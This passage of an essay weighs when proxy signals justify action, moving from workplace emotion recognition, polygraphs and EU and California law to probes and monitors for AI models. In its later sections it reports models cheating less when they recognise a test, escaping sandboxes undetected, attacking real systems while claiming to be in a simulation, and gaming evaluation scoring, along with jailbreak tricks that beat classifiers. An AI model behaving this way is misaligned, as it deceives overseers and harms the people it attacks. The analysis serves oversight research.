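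Suppose a call centre scores its employees' faces for anger and warns those who score high. When anger causes a scowl, the score has the connection Thomson asked for. But people also scowl when they concentrate, so a calm employee puzzling over a form might get the same score, and her scowl would need no special explanation. The warnings can't be justified by a high probability of anger either. Le Mau and her colleagues found that professional actors scowled in about 30% of angry scenarios and roughly 8% of others. If those rates held at the call centre, and employees were angry on one call in fifty, a scowling employee would be angry about 7% of the time.

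Even if the score is correct, the employee's anger isn't a wrong, unlike climbing the fence. An employee can be furious with a caller and still treat him politely. If the employer is worried about rudeness, he can listen to the recording.

### Answering a score

When a witness says she recognised one of Blue Bus's buses, the company can ask how far away she was and whether the street was lit. It may be able to show that all its buses were in the depot. The spectator who paid can only say that he paid, and any of the other 999 could say the same.

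An employee with a high anger score is not much better off. She can deny that she was angry, but her employer bought the software so that it wouldn't have to rely on her word. She can say that the sun was in her eyes, but neither she nor her manager can tell whether that mattered, because they don't know which part of the picture raised the score. A second measurement won't help if her brows are naturally low. Her best evidence usually comes from outside the score, such as the recording of the call, or figures on how often the software is wrong about people like her, which she would have to get from the company.

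Witnesses can be hard to question too. People who recognise a face often can't say how they did it, and nobody publishes their error rates. A developer could publish the software's error rates, which would help the employee argue that such scores are weak evidence in general, but she still wouldn't know what had gone wrong in her case.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, for instance with her explicit consent, she can demand human review, give her side and contest the result. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a harmful decision.

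California has taken a similar approach to employment. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 947, signed on 30 September, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the output of an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on such output, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, the employer must also give notice, and the rules take effect on 1 July 2027. The state's chamber of commerce opposed the bill over the cost of compliance.

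Corroboration helps more when it comes from a separate source. A manager who watches the same video and agrees that the employee looks angry adds little, because the manager is reading the same face and can easily make the same mistake. A customer's complaint would be separate evidence, and the employee could answer it.

### Europe's ban and its limits

The AI Act also has a rule for cases similar to the rodeo. *Recital 42* in its preamble states that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". The Act therefore bans AI systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a tax authority that picks out suspects by characteristics such as dual nationality and number of children. The ban has an exception, close to Thomson's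 condition, for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

A separate ban covers AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives scientific reasons for the ban and reasons to do with power. The scientific reasons are that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and generalises poorly, shortcomings that correspond to the first three criteria Barrett and her colleagues applied to faces. The other reasons are that these systems are intrusive and that employees and pupils are badly placed to refuse them, so the systems could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or whole groups.

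The ban reflects concern about unequal power more closely than doubts about the science. A call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, but it may track its customers'. A supermarket may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it has safeguards and doesn't track its staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but this doesn't protect the shopper, because the ban doesn't cover that use of cameras. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that doubts about the science apply everywhere, while the ban applies only in a few places. He has a point. Unequal power explains why employees need more protection than shoppers, but the software is no better at reading a shopper's face,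 and a shopper wrongly taken for a robber may be harmed.

The European Commission reads the ban broadly within workplaces and schools, applying it to job applicants and people working from home. Software may record that a newsreader is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so software that checks the wording of an email for anger falls outside it. Intentions are a harder case because the article mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines include intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds the law unclear on this. Its example is a system that analyses an employee's face in meetings for signs that she means to resign. Software that claims to detect lies in job interviews raises the same difficulty if it infers a lie directly from the face without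 identifying an emotion.

Under the guidelines, the exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. An employer may use a certified medical device to help an autistic employee understand his colleagues' feelings, but may not look for burnout or depression among the staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure stress in someone operating a dangerous machine if the stress would be a danger, but may not use the readings to judge her performance.

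The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act rolled back nothing already in force, but they did delay the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months. Those duties cover emotion recognition that the ban permits, such as the call centre's software for customers, so the people it is used on, who already have less protection, will wait longer for that protection.

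### California's narrower text

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on the same day as Senate Bill 947. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), public and private employers may not use an AI surveillance tool to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. The text includes no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 do.

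The law has no biometric condition, and its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications, so it seems to cover the email software that the European ban does not. But it defines an employee as someone whom an employer employs, which appears to leave out job applicants. Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety. The law also exempts work on aircraft, space, defence and national security, but only where a federal law or a binding federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

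The penalty is at most $500 for each violation. If each monitored employee counted as one violation, a company that scored 2,000 faces could owe up to $1 million, which might deter it. For a small firm, the penalty is trivial. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) also records earlier drafts, which would have let employees sue. Legislators removed that provision and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, so an employee who suspects her employer is scoring her face has to persuade an official to act.

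### Polygraphs in American workplaces and courts

The United States similarly restricted lie detectors with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from asking employees or applicants to take a lie detector test. The Act exempts government employers and some defence and security work, so agencies can still screen their staff for spies.

Under the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act, a private employer investigating a loss of money or property may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if she had access to what is missing and the employer has reasonable grounds, stated in writing, to suspect her. The employer can't dismiss her solely because of the test result or because she refused the test. Dismissal requires additional supporting evidence, but the facts that made the employer suspect her can count as that evidence. An innocent bookkeeper who had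 the key to the safe and is afraid of the machine could therefore still lose her job.

American courts have been wary of lie-detector evidence for a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court rejected evidence from a blood-pressure test for deception because scientists had not generally accepted the test. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting the lack of consensus on its reliability. State courts vary, and some admit polygraph results if both sides agreed beforehand.

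Scheffer was an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine, and he wanted to introduce as evidence a polygraph that had found no deception when he denied taking drugs. If a polygraph result is good enough to use against a defendant, it seems unfair to exclude it when it helps him. But the exclusion does at least treat both sides alike, and a defendant could take the test privately several times and mention only the result he liked.

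### The drowsy driver

None of this is a good argument against an alarm that wakes a lorry driver when a camera detects that her eyes have stayed shut too long. The European Commission doesn't regard this as emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state. But that distinction is less clear than it sounds, since a tired face can look like a sad one, as the Future of Privacy Forum warns.

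There are better reasons to allow it. Researchers can check the alarm against independent signs of sleepiness, such as drifting out of a lane, far more easily than they can find out whether somebody was angry. The driver knows whether she is awake, so she can ignore a false alarm. If the alarm is right, it may save her life and other people's. She may not be happy about a camera in the cab, and she would soon cover a device that beeped all day, but a mistaken beep does not imply that she did anything wrong.

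If the company instead keeps a log and dismisses the drivers with the most alarms, a driver with naturally narrow eyes might lose her job because of false alarms that previously had no consequences for her. Europe's emotion ban would not protect her, because it doesn't cover fatigue. The guidelines' rule against reusing safety readings to judge performance wouldn't either, because it applies to emotion systems. She would have to rely on data protection law or, in California, on Senate Bill 947, which would at least require the company to find other evidence that she was driving badly.

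## When acting on a signal is enough

How sure an overseer has to be before she acts on a signal depends on what she means to do about it. Dismissing an employee requires stronger evidence than sounding a warning beep for a lorry driver, because the driver can ignore the beep if it's mistaken.

### How sure an overseer has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the underlying state is present. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when it is present and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

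*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, they looked for the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*C*), where *B* is the benefit of treatment and *C* is its harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two extreme cases. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start it.

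Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a database, and preventing a mistaken deletion would save ten hours of work. Confirming takes the user a minute, so asking her is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 601, or 0.17%. Cancelling the whole job wastes two hours if she did want the deletion, which raises the threshold to 17%. A mild, reversible response can therefore be right on evidence that is much too weak to justify a drastic one. But mild responses often achieve less. A user who is asked too often will probably start clicking "yes" without reading most requests. If she reads only one in ten, the expected benefit of asking about a mistaken deletion falls to one hour, and the threshold rises to 1.6%.

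The rule requires a probability for *p*, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Say an engineer trains a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and 90% of those that score 0.9 are harmful. If only one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, then by Bayes' rule a real request that scores 0.9 has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful.

In their tests of probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by weighting the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. A single missed attack can still count for far more than a single false alarm, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an invented figure), one missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm.

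A detector without a state model can supply a trustworthy *p* under five conditions, each a matter of degree. The link between signal and state has to hold where people use the detector, and nobody should be optimising against the signal. Alarms should lead to a better second test. Someone has to learn the true state often enough to recalibrate the detector. Finally, the task has to be responding to what is happening now, because predicting behaviour in new circumstances takes more than a signal.

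### A link that holds in use

One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 14% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. The long prompts contained whole collections of code, so a brief harmful request hardly changed the average. A redesigned probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones, although its training included no long prompts.

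The new probe met the condition that the original had failed, at least for changes in length. The engineers could repair the probe because they knew why the link had broken, which is information the probe itself doesn't contain. They would have to check again before relying on it for another kind of change, such as conversations in a language missing from the training data.

### When the target responds to the rule

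A dirty lens doesn't change in response to the alarm that detects it. Job applicants, hackers and language models in training do respond, and Goodhart's law describes the usual result. Computer scientists study the human version as *strategic classification*. In the standard setup, a person with features *x* faces a classifier *f*. Changing her features by *a* costs her *c*(*a*; *x*), so she chooses the change that maximises

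*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*)

Much of the early work treated every such change as cheating and looked for classifiers that resist it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that some of the changes are real improvements. In their example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company gets better engineers. But if skilled people tend to contribute more and contributing doesn't improve their skill, applicants' scores rise without any change in ability. The company's records of past applicants could look identical in both cases.

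Miller and colleagues define *improvement* as the average change in true quality that results from people's responses to the classifier. *Gaming* changes the score without improving the quality. They prove that reliably designing classifiers that encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. The hiring example shows roughly why. Suppose applicants can realistically change only their open-source work. Then a rule that makes them better engineers exists only if open-source work causes skill. Someone with a general method for finding such rules, or for establishing that none exists, could vary which features applicants can change and use the results to infer the causal relationships.

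The company doesn't have to score the cause itself. A good mark in a coding test doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but applicants will practise if that is an easier way to raise the mark than cheating. The designer therefore has to know how hard each change is for people to make, as well as what it causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) addresses the further problem of training a classifier when people's true quality may change along with their features.

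An overseer who only watches a signal doesn't need to understand the state behind it. Once she rewards or punishes people for the signal, she needs to know which responses would change that state rather than just the signal. Similarly, training an AI model against a detector can make the model honest or merely stop the detector from flagging it.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to raise its score, to look for prompts that would defeat their defences. Some of the prompts it found gamed the scoring, because they were so long that they crashed the server and a missing response counted as a success.

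Monitors for misuse always face people who want to get past them, so they can't fully meet this condition, but they can still make evasion less worthwhile. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question through a piece of code, or had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Tricks like these also make the model perform worse. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The attacker's *c* in the formula above was therefore high, but it may not stay high, since the researchers expect that attackers can find tricks that do less damage.

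### When the model expects a test

Developers judge a new AI model largely by how it behaves in tests. This behaviour is a proxy signal, because developers want to know how the model will behave when the consequences are real. The two can differ if the model can recognise a test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

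A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving any differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These figures are tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison covers one task.

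If models do behave this way, a clean record is much weaker evidence. A model that cheats in 34% of runs has a 1.6% chance of completing ten runs without cheating. If it recognises the test and cheats in only 7% of runs, that chance rises to 48%.

Anthropic has looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that readings of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how far to discount the good results.

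Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

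### Two checks on a million transcripts

Suppose a monitor with a detection rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 3% reads a million transcripts, 100 of which are bad. It catches 94 of the bad ones and raises 29,997 false alarms. A second check, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, then reads only the transcripts the monitor flagged.

| Stage | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Chance that a flagged transcript is bad |
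|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 94 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| With an independent second check | 85 | 300 | 22% |
| With a second check that errs on the same transcripts | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A 0.3% chance is enough to justify sending all 30,091 transcripts to a second check, which takes few resources and harms nobody, but it is far too low to justify closing the accounts. People could read the 385 transcripts that remain after the second check.

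The checks are independent if the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless transcript that the monitor wrongly flagged than any other harmless transcript. That might easily be untrue. If the monitor flags lessons in computer security because they contain hackers' vocabulary, a second check that responds to the same vocabulary will flag them too. In the worst case, all of the second check's mistakes fall on transcripts that the monitor has already flagged. Its 1% false positive rate across all 999,900 harmless transcripts then leaves 9,999 false alarms, 33 times as many as before, along with five more true ones.

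An agency that uses a polygraph to screen its staff for spies fails this condition in a simpler way, because it has no better test to give the people the polygraph flags.

Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in 2026 includes a case in which a monitor repeated a model's mistake. Claude models doing hacking exercises were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and they broke into real systems. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed this incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Separate classifiers that Anthropic had built to catch cyberattacks would have blocked it.

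### Probes in deployment

Anthropic has built a two-stage system to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange using Claude's activations. If the score is high enough, a small language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score gives the two nearly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in "shadow" mode for a month, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

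On attempted attacks, the scores of the system's two stages, the probe and the classifier, were less closely related than the scores of two text classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers did. The activations therefore seem to contain useful evidence that a reader of the text tends to miss. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. People hired to attack the full system spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

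Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a design with two thresholds for a probe's score. Requests with low scores go through, those with high scores set off the defence, and a language model classifies those in between. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Reflection AI built a probe to detect cyber misuse of its model Beam. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions. A language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on a separate chip reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6%. But all the training labels came from a language model, so the probe may have learned that model's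 mistakes. In a replay of earlier attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Attackers can't adapt in a replay, so the probe would probably do worse against people who knew about it.

### Finding out about mistakes

Even a good detector needs regular correction. UK AISI had a monitor to detect AI models cheating in tests of their abilities. Researchers revised it several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. They still treat the number of cases it finds as a minimum.

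False alarms are fairly easy to find because somebody reads the alarms, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example above, the monitor leaves six bad transcripts among the 969,909 it doesn't flag. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have only a 6% chance of finding one. She would do better to plant transcripts she knows are bad and count how many the monitor catches, although planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones.

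Missed cases sometimes turn up by luck. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four incidents. While preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff came across more transcripts with internet access and discovered the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases is reassuring, but four is a small number to test a search on.

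Acting on a prediction can also prevent people from learning that it was wrong. Suppose a hospital withholds an exhausting treatment from patients whom a program expects to die soon. Many of them die, so the program looks accurate, even if the treatment would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that hospitals should judge such programs more by what happens to patients than by how accurate the predictions are. An employer who fires everyone with a high anger score has a similar problem, because he never learns how they would have treated customers if they had stayed.

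### Responding now and predicting later

The same incidents at Anthropic include a task that suits a detector and one that doesn't. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught what the models had done when the company tested them. They only had to recognise an attack in progress. For that they needed no world model, just as an agent with immediate goals needs none. The company's audits before release had given no warning of anything so serious. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits, so the auditors had to foresee what a model would do in a situation that nobody had thought of.

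Predicting that requires finding out why the model acts as it does. Anthropic's researchers later began to do this by *resampling*, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in the transcript after changing the evidence it is given. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

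The two models did similar things, apparently for different reasons, so stating more clearly what is authorised might restrain only one of them. Anthropic originally reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now accepts that it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

### What evidence oversight needs

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence overseers should depend on as AI models become more capable. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for behavioural evidence. A method that reads a model's internals might indicate that an action will have terrible consequences, but people might not see how, even after an explanation. The post argues that this is unlikely to convince enough people to take a drastic step, such as withdrawing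 the model, however well tested the method is. They would need to see the model do something they could recognise as bad.

Redwood Research still sees uses for readings of a model's internals. They could lead investigators to an input on which the model plainly misbehaves, help them choose between explanations of something it has done, or prompt staff to tighten precautions. Redwood also warns that almost any model might look bad if investigators search hard enough for an input that makes it misbehave.

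One objection to relying on behaviour is that it is becoming less informative. UK AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. With the sandbox's protections at their weakest, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, conclude that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they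 expected.

This strengthens the case for using probes to read activations. A probe can score every token with very little compute, and the FIBS probes could distinguish lies from honest denials even when the text contained no clues. A probe's alarm doesn't need to be convincing by itself, because it can trigger a slower and better check. But a probe can stop working when developers update the model, and nobody knows how well probes would work on a model that had learned to evade them.

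Other researchers hold that only deep understanding is enough for overseeing very capable systems. Such a system might behave well for as long as it had to, then do harm through steps that look innocent to everyone. The problem arises when people can no longer check, as in the thought experiment about the diamond. On this view, an overseer has to understand a system's workings well enough to tell what it is aiming for. The main difficulty is that nobody yet understands a large language model that well, and today's systems need monitors in the meantime.

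People disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. A probe's alarm is enough to pause an agent. Withdrawing a popular model is costly and needs the agreement of many people, so Redwood Research is probably right that those people will need to see behaviour they can examine. The argument for deep understanding is strongest when a company is considering giving a system powers that the company could not take back. If wrongly trusting the system would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the decision rule favours restriction whenever the chance of a dangerous aim is above 0.1%. Good test results may not bring the chance down that far. Ten clean runs only halve the odds that a model is like Fable 5.2, which cheats less when it recognises a test, rather than one that never cheats.

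### AI models and people as targets

An overseer can examine an AI model in ways that no examiner can use on a person. She can read all the model's activations, while a polygraph records only a few changes in the body. She can also rerun the model from the same moment hundreds of times with one fact altered, whereas an employee interviewed a second time remembers the first interview.

These advantages have limits. Rerunning a model doesn't help if a probe meant to detect honesty detects obedience instead, because the same error will occur on every run. And an examiner can guess roughly what another person wants and fears, which is much harder with an AI model.

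Mistakes about an AI model usually do less harm than mistakes about a person, since the developer can often just restart the task. The same probability that something is wrong can therefore justify acting against an AI agent but not against an employee.

The decision rule doesn't account for rights. For a large enough *B*, it would let an employer scan all his staff for signs of disloyalty and dismiss anyone with a high score. The law forbids some of this, however large the benefit. An AI model has no legal right to privacy or to hear the evidence against it, so its developer can test it constantly and shut it down on a weak signal.

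But using a monitor to check an AI model's activations for signs of misuse often means judging the user. Some of the 300 false alarms that remain after both checks would probably involve security engineers and students. Refusing one reply inconveniences them only slightly. Before a company closes someone's account or calls the police, it should have a person read the transcript and give the user a chance to explain it.
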